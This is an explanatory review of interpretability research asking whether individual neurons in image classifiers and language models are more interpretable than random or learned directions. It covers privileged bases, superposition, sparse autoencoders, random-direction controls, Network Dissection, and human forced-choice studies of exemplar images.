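# Measuring whether neurons are more interpretable than random directions: human studies and automated scores

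## Neurons, directions and what it means to call one more interpretable

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes. They usually start by asking what some small part of the network responds to, traditionally a single neuron. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but many respond to things with no apparent connection. Partly for that reason, researchers in much recent work have abandoned neurons and use algorithms to look for better units, each built by combining many neurons. Whether this is justified depends on what they compare neurons with and what they mean by "interpretable", and researchers have made different choices on both.

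### Activation vectors, neurons and directions

When a network processes a photograph, a given layer produces a list of n numbers, h = (h₁, …, hₙ), called the layer's activation vector. A neuron (or unit) is one position in the list, and its activation is the number in that position. In a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, "neuron" usually means a channel, meaning one filter's responses at every position in the image. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, average those responses to get one number per image.

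The possible activation vectors h form an n-dimensional activation space. A direction is a vector u of length 1 in that space, and its activation on an input is the dot product u·h = u₁h₁ + … + uₙhₙ. A neuron is the special case where u has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. A basis is a set of n directions whose activations together determine h, and the neuron basis is the set of all n single-neuron directions. Rotating the neuron basis gives another basis that carries the same information along different axes.

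An invented example uses three photographs, a layer with two neurons, and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Direction (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Car | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Dog | 3 | 4 | 5 |

For the dog, the direction's activation is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Neuron 2 responds most to the car but almost as much to the dog, so it is polysemantic, meaning it responds to unrelated patterns. An exemplar is a natural input that activates a unit strongly. The dog is the direction's strongest exemplar, although it is not the strongest exemplar of either neuron.

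### Why the neuron basis might be special

In a purely linear network, there would be no reason to expect a neuron to be more interpretable than any other direction. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the simplest case, a two-layer network f(x) = W₂W₁x. If the first layer's output is multiplied by any rotation O and the second layer undoes it, the network computes W₂O⁻¹OW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x. The rotation changes the neurons' values without changing the network's output, so a single neuron could stand for anything.

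Most layers also apply a nonlinearity, commonly ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which breaks the symmetry. For example, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The choice of axes therefore changes the result. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture makes the coordinate axes different from other directions and may encourage meaningful features to line up with them.

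Brown and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. They rotated a layer's values at random just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. Retraining could not undo the rotation. When they did this to one layer after another, the damage was about as bad as if those layers had never been trained. But they also found that networks trained from different random starting points did not end up with the same neurons, even when the networks were very wide. So the axes matter to a given network, but there seems to be no single correct set of them.

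A theoretical argument suggests that, under some conditions, different networks should converge on the same neurons. ReLU puts a kink in a layer's output where a neuron crosses zero, and a linear change of coordinates cannot remove it. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, use this to prove that if two networks match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers, then the neurons the task uses in the earlier layer must match one to one, apart from rescaling. The guaranteed share of matched neurons is m/d, where d is the width of the layer and m is the smallest number of used neurons with which such a network can solve the task. If a task needs 300 neurons and the layer has 1,000, the guaranteed share is 30%. The guarantee is weak for very wide networks, which may partly explain why Brown and colleagues saw no convergence in theirs.

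A neuron can matter to the network and still mean nothing to a person, so being privileged does not make it interpretable. Klindt and colleagues suggest one reason a privileged neuron might be interpretable. The values of three neurons before ReLU have eight possible combinations of signs, each defining a region. ReLU leaves the all-positive region unchanged, collapses the all-negative region to zero, flattens three regions onto planes shared by two neurons, and squeezes the other three onto the axis of a single neuron. Inputs in those last three regions activate only one neuron. Klindt and colleagues hypothesize that neurons which are often active alone should be easier to understand, and in their data, neurons that tended to fire along with the rest scored lower on their interpretability measure.

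### Why it might not be

The main argument against neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, along overlapping directions. The invented layer above does this, representing three animals and vehicles in two dimensions, with no neuron left for the dog. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small artificial networks. They trained one to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones along one axis each and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

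This causes interference between features. In the table, the dog direction has an activation of 4 on a car, though the interference is this severe because the example has only two dimensions. An n-dimensional space has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. If features are also rare, two of them seldom occur together, and the network can filter out most of the interference. A layer under pressure to represent more features than it has neurons may therefore have polysemantic neurons even though its basis is privileged.

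In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, layers pass information through the residual stream, a running sum to which each block adds its output. No nonlinearity acts on the stream's coordinates one by one, and every block reads and writes the stream through a matrix. In principle, one could rotate the stream and adjust all the matrices to compensate without changing what the model computes, so the stream's coordinates should be no more meaningful than random directions.

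The coordinates of the residual stream are not quite arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters in which 20 to 60 of a typical layer's 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should look like draws from a normal distribution, whose kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) is 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and a random rotation brought it to almost exactly 3. After ruling out the normalisation step and rounding error, they suspected the training algorithm, Adam, which rescales the update to each weight separately. The LessWrong post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this, since a small model trained with plain gradient descent did not show the effect.

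Extreme values need not carry meaning. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing for meaning by measuring whether single coordinates of one language model correlate with single coordinates of another. Across 12 pairs of models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny, but the original axes scored higher in every pair. The best rotation they could find gave a much higher correlation than either. They also point out that an axis can beat random directions on this test and still respond to several unrelated things.

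"Neurons" in a language model can refer to different objects. Each transformer block contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with a wide hidden layer, where a nonlinearity acts on each coordinate, and an output, where none does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work on tracing computations used the output coordinates as its neuron baseline. By switching to the hidden layer, they accounted for the same behaviour with roughly a hundredth as many units. A method that outperforms "neurons" may therefore have been compared with the weaker of these two baselines.

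### Sparse autoencoders

A learned direction is one that an algorithm finds by fitting the activations. Principal component analysis and clustering both do this, but the most common method for language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active directions out of a large set. Given an activation vector x, it computes f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc), where g is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, and the matrix W_enc and the offsets b_pre and b_enc are learned. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent. The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's decoder direction and adds up the results, plus a constant, to approximate x. There are usually several times more latents than neurons, and training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most latents at zero on any one input. Besides its direction,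 a latent has an encoder that determines when it is active. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the common JumpReLU variant, in which a latent's activation is zero below a learned threshold and passes through unchanged above it. With a threshold of 4.5, the dog direction in the table would have zero activation on cats and cars. Comparing latents with bare directions therefore varies both the direction and the threshold.

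### Three comparisons

Calling a neuron or direction "more interpretable" requires saying what it is being compared with. Comparing neurons with random directions (typically drawn with every orientation equally likely) tests whether the network's own axes are any easier to interpret. Comparing neurons with learned directions tests whether an algorithm can improve on those axes. Comparing learned directions with random ones tests whether the algorithm made the difference or almost any direction would have done as well.

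It is easy to mistake one of these for another. Here are invented average scores for three layers, where higher means more interpretable on some fixed measure.

| | Random directions | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Layer B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Layer C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Learned directions score 0.20 higher than neurons in all three layers. Neurons score higher than random directions in layer A but lower in layer B. In layer C, both neurons and learned directions score lower than random ones. If a paper reported only the last two columns, readers could not distinguish these layers.

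The other wins are no more informative on their own. If neurons score 0.60 and random directions score 0.50, learned directions could still score 0.80, 0.55 or 0.40. If learned directions score 0.80 and random directions score 0.50, neurons could still score 0.95. Two results can be combined: if learned directions beat neurons and neurons beat random directions, then learned directions beat random ones. But this holds only when both results come from the same measure on the same layer, and results from two different papers may well not.

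Superposition is often cited as a reason to expect neurons to be less interpretable than other directions, but on its own it predicts only that a good algorithm can find more interpretable directions, not that random directions will be more interpretable. If features pointed in directions unrelated to the neuron axes, a neuron would mix several features, but so would a random direction, and the two should be about equally interpretable.

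### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Sometimes "interpretable" means only that the images that activate a direction most strongly look alike. This is quick to check, and Klindt and colleagues automate it by averaging the similarity between the top five images. But images can look alike without showing which of their shared features the direction responds to. If the top images are all white dogs on grass, nobody can tell from them whether the direction responds to dogs, white fur or grass.

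In a stricter test, a person predicts activations on new inputs. The participant sees images that activate the unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then picks which of two new images activates it more. A unit whose top exemplars are all white dogs could fail this test as soon as a black dog appears. A wheel detector could pass even though its exemplars (a pram, a train, a bicycle) have little in common overall, because a person can spot the wheel. The result also depends on which activations the test covers. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) warns that the inputs that produce a neuron's weaker activations often differ a great deal from its top exemplars, so the exemplars are not a reliable guide to them.

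Under the third meaning, a neuron or direction is interpretable if a model can predict its activations from a written explanation. One language model writes the explanation, say "mentions of dogs", and another predicts the activations from that alone. Some patterns that people match easily by sight, such as an odd texture, are hard to put into words and will score poorly. Perhaps more worrying, a polysemantic neuron could get a high score, because "cats, sports cars and tax forms" might predict its activations very well.

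The first three meanings concern what makes a unit active. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) distinguishes this from a fourth, the relation between the unit's activation and the model's output. Researchers test that relation by changing or removing the activation and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Arora and colleagues, for instance, found that around a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model continued a sentence with a singular or a plural verb. A perfect dog detector that no later layer uses would pass every test based on inputs but explain nothing about the model's behaviour. A neuron whose exemplars show no apparent pattern might still be easy to understand by its effect on the output, if it raises the probability of plural verbs whenever it is active.

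Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, draw a related distinction between whether people can understand an explanation and whether it accurately reflects what the network does. They measure the first with a user study, and the second by how much of the layer's variation a set of directions captures and how much the network's accuracy falls when those directions are removed. Their extreme example is the layer's own equation, which is as complete as an explanation can be but very hard to interpret.

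## Random directions as a control, and the first tests

Studies can use several ways to choose the random directions they compare neurons with, and the method can make a neuron look more or less interpretable.

### Ways of drawing a random direction

The simplest way to draw a random direction is isotropically, with every orientation equally likely. Drawing an independent standard normal number for each neuron and dividing the resulting vector by its Euclidean length gives such a direction, which does not depend on the data. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the layer's activations (the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair), then the activation along a direction u has variance uᵀΣu. Averaged over isotropic draws, this equals the average variance of a neuron, but an isotropic direction may be active on far more inputs than a neuron is.

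A second method uses the activation data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, estimate Σ from 100,000 tokens of text, draw a vector from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and scale it to length 1. These covariance-matched directions tend to point along the orientations in which the activations vary most. Suppose half the neurons in a large layer have variance 9, the other half have variance 1, and all are independent. Isotropic directions then have an average variance of 5, the same as the neurons, while covariance-matched ones have about (81 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 8.2. Covariance-matched directions are therefore more typical of the layer's activity but less like an average neuron. In one autoencoder whose encoder directions Korznikov and colleagues fixed at random, the share of variance it could reconstruct fell from 0.475 with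 isotropic directions to 0.112 with covariance-matched ones.

Some experiments push an activation vector along a random direction and observe how the model's output changes. Some earlier work used isotropic pushes, and later work pushed the current activation towards another, randomly generated one with a realistic mean and covariance. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) points out that the direction "target minus current" contains the negative of the current activation, so part of the push shrinks what was already there. The paper proposes using the difference between two other generated activations instead. If these come from a normal distribution, the mean cancels and the difference has the same distribution of orientations as a covariance-matched draw.

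Researchers can also replace the whole neuron basis at once by multiplying every activation vector by a random rotation matrix Q. Each row of Q is an isotropic direction on its own, but the rows are perpendicular to one another, so together they keep all the information in the layer and the same total variance. This allows comparisons between whole layers, for example by counting how many different things their units detect. With independently drawn directions, a low count could occur because several of them were similar by chance.

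None of these controls makes a direction as sparse as a neuron. ReLU sets many neurons to zero on most inputs, whereas a random direction almost always has some activation. One can correct for this by setting the random direction's activations below a threshold to zero. If the neuron is active on 2% of inputs, the threshold is the value that the random direction exceeds on 2% of inputs. This doesn't change the order of the strongest inputs, so it doesn't affect tests that use only top exemplars, but it can greatly affect tests that score predictions on ordinary text.

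| Control | What it holds fixed | What it lets vary |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic direction | Length, and variance on average | Sparsity, and how well the direction fits the data |
| Covariance-matched direction | The overall pattern of variation in the layer | Sparsity, and variance compared with a neuron |
| Random rotation of the basis | Number of directions, total variance and information | Which axes carry the information, and how sparsely |
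| Direction with a threshold | Share of inputs on which it is active | Which inputs those are |

### How much of one neuron a random direction picks up

In a layer of 2,048 neurons, a random direction is a unit vector with one weight per neuron. The squared weights add up to 1, so their average is 1/2,048 and a typical weight is 1/√2,048, or about 0.022. If a neuron that detects cats fires at 10, it adds about 0.22 to the activation along the random direction. If the other 2,047 neurons vary independently, each with standard deviation 1, their weighted sum has a standard deviation of about 1. The cat signal is therefore ten times the usual variation on the neuron itself, but only about a fifth of the background noise along the random direction.

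A random direction should not be sparse even if every neuron is, because the activation along it is a sum of thousands of small independent contributions. Such a sum is close to normally distributed, with no clear gap between "on" and "off". Elhage, Lasenby and Olah saw something like this in the residual stream, where a random rotation removed the extreme values.

A random direction's exemplars should also have little in common. Background noise alone exceeds 2.58 on about 0.5% of inputs. If cats appear in 1% of images and add 0.22, they make up only about 1.8% of the images above that level. Some neurons get more weight than others, but the largest of the 2,048 weights is typically only about 3.5 times the average, so even the neuron with that weight adds less than 0.8.

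The calculation doesn't hold if neurons fire together. Suppose a cat makes k neurons fire at 10 each. Their weights in the random direction have random signs, so many of their contributions cancel, but the typical size of the total still grows with √k. Here is the effect for a random direction with a positive total, which about half of them have, with the background noise kept at 1.

| Neurons firing at 10 for a cat | Typical addition to the direction | Share of cats among images above 2.58 |
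|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.70 | 6% |
| 100 | 2.2 | 42% |

If a hundred neurons, under 5% of the layer, fired together on cats, a random direction would look rather like a cat detector. How interpretable random directions look depends on the number of independent patterns in the layer's activity, which may be far smaller than the number of neurons. If a few dozen such patterns dominated the layer, many random directions would have recognisable exemplars even if the network used none of those directions.

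Another problem is that a few images with unusually large activation vectors can appear among the exemplars of many unrelated directions. The activation of a vector h along an isotropic random direction typically has size |h|/√n, so an image whose vector is twice the usual length tends to get activations twice as large, positive or negative, along every random direction.

### Looking at the top images

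Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made the first well-known comparison of neurons with random directions in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Researchers at the time often studied an image classifier by collecting the images that activated a neuron most strongly and looking for what they shared. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this method assumes the neurons of the last feature layer form a specially meaningful basis. They repeated the procedure with random directions, collecting the images whose activation vectors had the largest dot product with each direction.

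The images for random directions also seemed to share meaningful properties, and Szegedy and colleagues judged random directions and individual neurons indistinguishable in this respect. They concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole, and doubted that networks separate different factors into different neurons.

The calculation above suggests that the random directions should have looked much worse if the neurons had been independent. A likely reason they did not is that the last feature layer feeds a classifier, so images of the same class need to produce similar activation vectors there, and many neurons will tend to respond to them together. If so, the coherent exemplars are evidence that the activations are organised by content, but weaker evidence about whether the neuron axes are special. The comparison also relied on visual inspection, without a score or count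 that could have shown neurons to be meaningful somewhat more often than random directions.

### Counting matches with labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) proposed a score for interpretability in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, a dataset of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts the labels mark individual pixels, so researchers can check whether a neuron responds to the lamp in a photograph or to the table beneath it.

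They treat each channel k of a convolutional layer as an attempt to outline a concept. First they record its activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold T_k that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. Then they enlarge the channel's map of activations to the size of the labels, and mark the region M_k(x) of image x where the enlarged map reaches T_k. If L_c(x) is the region of the image labelled with concept c, the score is the intersection over union:

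IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here |·| is the number of pixels, and the sums run over the images that have at least one label in the same category as c. The channel counts as a detector of c if the score exceeds 0.04. If it exceeds 0.04 for several concepts, the channel is matched only to the one with the highest score.

This cut-off is quite lenient. Suppose a channel marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 3,000, and 200 pixels are in both. The IoU is 200/(1,000 + 3,000 − 200) = 0.053, so the channel counts as a lamp detector even though 80% of what it marks is something else. With an overlap of 150 pixels, the score would be 0.039 and the channel would not count as one.

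A layer's score is the number of different concepts that at least one of its channels detects. This is called the number of unique detectors, so ten channels that all detect lamps add only one to the total.

Bau and colleagues used this to choose between two hypotheses. If interpretable concepts appear along most directions, as Szegedy and colleagues' result suggested, then rotating the basis should change which concepts the units detect but not how many. If training produces a special basis, rotation should reduce the number of concepts detected. They used a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories. To the 256 channels of its last convolutional layer, conv5, they applied a rotation drawn uniformly from all rotations in 256 dimensions. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. They also rotated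 the basis gradually from the original to the random one, and the count fell as the rotation grew.

The test also controls for sparsity. Each unit, whether a neuron or a rotated direction, has its own threshold, so it marks about 0.5% of positions. The rotated directions therefore did not do worse simply because they were active more often.

Rotation does not have to reduce accuracy, because the layers after conv5 can undo it first, as in the two-layer linear network described earlier. The network then gives exactly the same answers as before. Bau and colleagues concluded that researchers need to measure how well a layer supports classification separately from how interpretable its units are.

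Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, checked whether a network could also learn to use a rotated layer. They froze an AlexNet up to the pooling step after conv5, then reinitialised and retrained the layers above it. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one. Brown and colleagues' networks could not recover this way, but their rotation came just before a nonlinearity. In AlexNet the next step was a fully connected layer, whose weights can absorb a rotation completely.

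Crosley and Goo, in student slides on *Network Dissection*, say that the test should use several matrices and report the spread, and note that a rotation that only swaps axes would leave the count unchanged. In 256 dimensions, a uniformly random rotation has almost no chance of coming close to such a swap. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects. The count fell substantially for both, and fell further for the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with.

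The advantage of neurons over random directions may also depend on how the network was trained. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell significantly. They suspect the rescaling makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes as it learns. They did not test this explanation directly, but if it is right, a result for the original AlexNet may overstate the advantage of neurons in other image classifiers.

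### Why the two tests disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from judging directions by their top images. Zhou and colleagues compared the best single-channel detectors of five concepts with the best detectors of the same concepts after a rotation. For most of the concepts, the original channels did better on both top image patches and IoU. But for some, such as heads, the rotated direction's top patches looked highly consistent even though its IoU over the whole dataset was lower. Anyone who saw only those patches could have reached Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion about that direction. The IoU covers every position above the threshold, a much larger sample than the few images a person looks at.

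Without a count, it is also hard to tell whether neurons and random directions are meaningful equally often, even if there are meaningful examples of both. If 80% of neurons and 40% of random directions had coherent exemplars, it would be easy to find several good examples of each. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article about synthetic images that strongly activate parts of a network, reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. This evidence is also informal, but it shows that most of what Szegedy and colleagues saw is compatible with a real advantage for neurons.

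The 80% figure probably exaggerates that advantage, however, because a cut-off can turn a modest decline in the match into a large decline in the count. If every neuron had an IoU of 0.05 and every rotated direction had 0.035, the match would be 30% weaker but the number of detectors would fall to zero. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off did not alter how networks ranked, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size. They also counted distinct concepts, and 80% fewer concepts need not mean 80% fewer interpretable units.

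The fixed list of concepts is a more serious concern. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it detects something people understand but Broden lacks. The list was the same before and after the rotation, so these gaps could explain the drop only if the list missed what rotated directions respond to much more often than what neurons respond to. This is possible, because a random combination of channels might respond to something people can recognise by sight but have no single word for, such as round objects against a striped background, and so would score badly against a list of English words.

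Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement. They showed raters fifteen images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In conv5, 194 of the 256 channels were interpretable by the raters' standard. Among these, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. So the list misses a fair amount even for neurons, particularly in early layers, where people and the algorithm may describe a pattern differently. But the raters judged only neurons, so we cannot tell whether the labels fit rotated directions as well, or how many rotated directions people would have called interpretable.

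Crosley and Goo started with images of one concept instead of the neurons' top images. They computed the direction that accounted for most of the variation in the activations for those images. A single neuron dominated this direction for birds, but no neuron stood out for trains. Various combinations of neurons in the train direction seemed to match circles, rows of boxes and, oddly, dog faces. Two concepts are too few to conclude much, but the result suggests that some concepts line up with a neuron and others do not. A count for the whole layer would hide this difference.

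A fixed list of concepts can also mislead when the sets of directions differ in size. *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) used a list of linguistic concepts to compare several sets of directions in the language model GPT-2 medium. For each concept, Kearney sampled 5,000 tokens that fitted it and 5,000 that did not. He used half to choose a threshold on each direction and half to test it, then kept the most accurate direction from each set. The input weights of MLP neurons, treated as directions in the residual stream, usually did best. After the attention step in layer 5, for instance, the best of them identified repeated tokens with 94% accuracy, against 62% for the best residual-stream coordinate.

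GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each MLP and only 1,024 residual-stream coordinates, so the neurons had four times as many chances to match a concept by luck. The neurons' 4,096 output weight vectors usually came second, although the privileged-basis argument doesn't predict that. Kearney points out that many neurons have similar input and output weights, which may be part of the reason. Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap for repeated tokens, but it might well explain smaller ones, such as 64% against 61% at the same point for recognising the third-to-last token of a sentence. The comparison did not include a set of 4,096 random directions, which would have shown how much of the advantage came from having more directions alone.

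Bau and colleagues' rotation avoids this problem because it compares 256 channels with 256 rotated directions. Overall, the evidence favours neurons over random directions in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and much of the disagreement arose because the earlier test had no score. It is less clear how large the advantage is for a person. Measuring it would require giving people the same task for neurons and for random directions, without telling them which was which, and counting how often they succeeded.

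## What people are asked to predict in the human studies

Measuring how well people understand a neuron requires a task with right and wrong answers. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed one in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, and later studies have reused it.

### One trial of the forced-choice task

The screen shows nine reference images that activate the neuron strongly, nine that activate it weakly, and two query images in the middle, one from each end of the neuron's activation range. The participant picks the query they think activates the neuron more. They do this by clicking a number from 1 to 3, which also records their confidence. The screen then shows the correct answer.

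Suppose the strong references include a zebra, a barcode and a striped awning, and the weak ones show fog, snow and clear sky. The queries are a striped deckchair and a calm lake. Most people would pick the deckchair, which requires no knowledge of neural networks. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that the strong references were a computer program's "favorite images". In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked only which query matched the strong references better.

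Borowski and colleagues recorded each channel before ReLU and averaged it over all positions in the image, so the result can be negative. The weak references are the images with the lowest values. "Weakly" is therefore slightly misleading, because these images may show something that lowers the neuron's activation, and not just scenes that lack its preferred pattern. ReLU then sets negative values to zero, so some of the differences participants learn from the weak references never reach later layers.

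### What accuracy measures

A neuron's score is the share of trials that participants get right. Guessing alone gives 50%, so accuracy overstates how often people know the answer. If they know it on a fraction k of trials and guess on the rest, accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2a − 1. Under this rough model, 90% accuracy means knowing the answer 80% of the time, and 70% accuracy means knowing it 40%.

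A correct choice also doesn't show that the participant has the right idea. Someone who thinks the invented neuron detects stripes will pick the deckchair, but so will someone who thinks it detects high contrast or man-made objects. A query can distinguish these ideas only if they lead to different choices, which is seldom the case with extreme queries.

Borowski and colleagues deliberately used extreme queries to get an upper bound on how much the references could help. They ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by activation. Because of a small coding error, the strong query always came from 91st to 110th place, and the weak query from the bottom 20. Both were within the most extreme 0.22% of images at their end of the ranking.

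Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much this matters by using less extreme queries. In their standard version, the strong queries ranked just below the references, among the ImageNet images that activate the neuron most. In harder versions, they took the strong queries from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the neuron's activations and left the references unchanged. Even at the 99th percentile, about 12,800 of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images activate the neuron more than the query does. They ran the experiment on two networks, a standard ResNet-50 and one trained on captioned images. When the references were photographs, accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the 95th and 85th.

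The harder task may be unfair if a neuron responds to one thing when it is most active and to something else at lower activations. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This is weak evidence against that possibility, since a smooth distribution can contain several kinds of image. In any case, if people can predict a neuron only at its extremes, they don't understand most of its behaviour. The neurons that people predicted best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they still predicted well in the harder versions.

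The difficulty of the queries also affects comparisons between neurons and other directions. If people score 96% on neurons, they can score at most 4 points higher on another set of directions, even if those directions are much clearer. If the queries are so hard that everyone scores close to 50%, no difference will show up. A tie between two sets of directions is informative only when both scores are well away from 50% and 100%.

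Scores for single neurons are also noisy. Zimmermann and colleagues had 30 people judge each neuron. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard deviation of the measured score is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or about 7 percentage points. Averages over many neurons are much more reliable.

Finally, people may score above 50% without learning anything about what activates a neuron. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strong references with images from the middle of each neuron's ranking, which carry little or no information about what the neuron detects. Participants still got 60.0% right for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. They could rule out a query because it resembled the weak references. The two queries also often show quite different subjects, a confound that later experiments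 tried to remove.

Colin and colleagues argue that this reverses an earlier ranking. ResNet-50 had scored higher than ViT-B/32, 83% to 80%, but it is only 23 points above its own baseline, while ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own. This reversal depends on subtracting the baseline from each score, though. People closed about 57% of the gap between the baseline and 100% for both networks. The control shows convincingly that small differences in raw accuracy between networks mean little, but it doesn't establish which of these two is easier to understand.

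### Why photographs became the usual references

Borowski and colleagues set out to test feature visualisations, which are synthetic images made by starting from noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. These images are appealing because they should contain only what activates the neuron, without the other things that appear in photographs. The study included photographs (natural exemplars) as a simple baseline.

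In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels of InceptionV1, an older image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. They were right on 92 ± 2% of trials with natural exemplars (photographs), which served as the baseline, and 82 ± 4% with feature visualisations, where the margins are two standard errors. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any reference images, they were close to chance.

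A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the number of reference images. With one strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic images. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it was 91% and 72%, so the extra images helped much more when they were photographs. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between the ten experts and the thirteen non-experts, which made it reasonable to move later studies online. In the first experiment, accuracy was only slightly higher for channels hand-picked for their clear visualisations than for randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant.

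Later studies also found that people predict more accurately from photographs than from synthetic images. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, repeated the comparison with 260 online participants, whose accuracy was 84 ± 3% with photographs and 65 ± 3% with synthetic images. The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues covered nine image classifiers, with 84 randomly selected neurons from each and more than 1,900 participants. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% across the networks, and it was higher than with synthetic images in all seven networks where people saw both. In the harder version with queries from the 99th percentile, accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance.

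That study's main purpose was to test whether larger networks have more interpretable neurons. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. Neither more parameters nor more training images made neurons more interpretable. The newest architectures scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, although most differences between networks were not statistically significant.

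Photographs may have an unfair advantage over synthetic images, since the queries are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that researchers mainly want to explain how networks respond to natural images. Synthetic images aren't much use for that purpose if people can't use them to predict a neuron's response to a photograph, even if they isolate the cause of its activation. This seems right, but it leaves open whether synthetic images contain less information or people are worse at reading it.

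Photographs are also more practical than synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues needed between two and 90 minutes on a graphics processor for each batch of synthetic images, and the best settings varied even between neurons in the same layer. They found no accepted method for vision transformers, so they didn't test synthetic images on those. Researchers can find exemplar photographs in the same way for neurons, random directions and learned directions, without tuning settings for each.

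### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Recognising which images activate a neuron is easier than knowing what in those images activates it. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues tested the harder task on 18 InceptionV1 channels. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering about 16% of the image. In one copy they placed the patch where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate the channel and were asked to choose the copy that activated it more. Both copies show the same scene, so participants couldn't find the answer just by recognising the right kind of scene.

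There were five versions of the task, each with 50 online participants. The two lead researchers also did all five, as an estimate of the best performance one could expect. Zimmermann and colleagues report these accuracies, with margins of 3 to 5 points:

| References | Online participants | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
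| Photographs blurred outside the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

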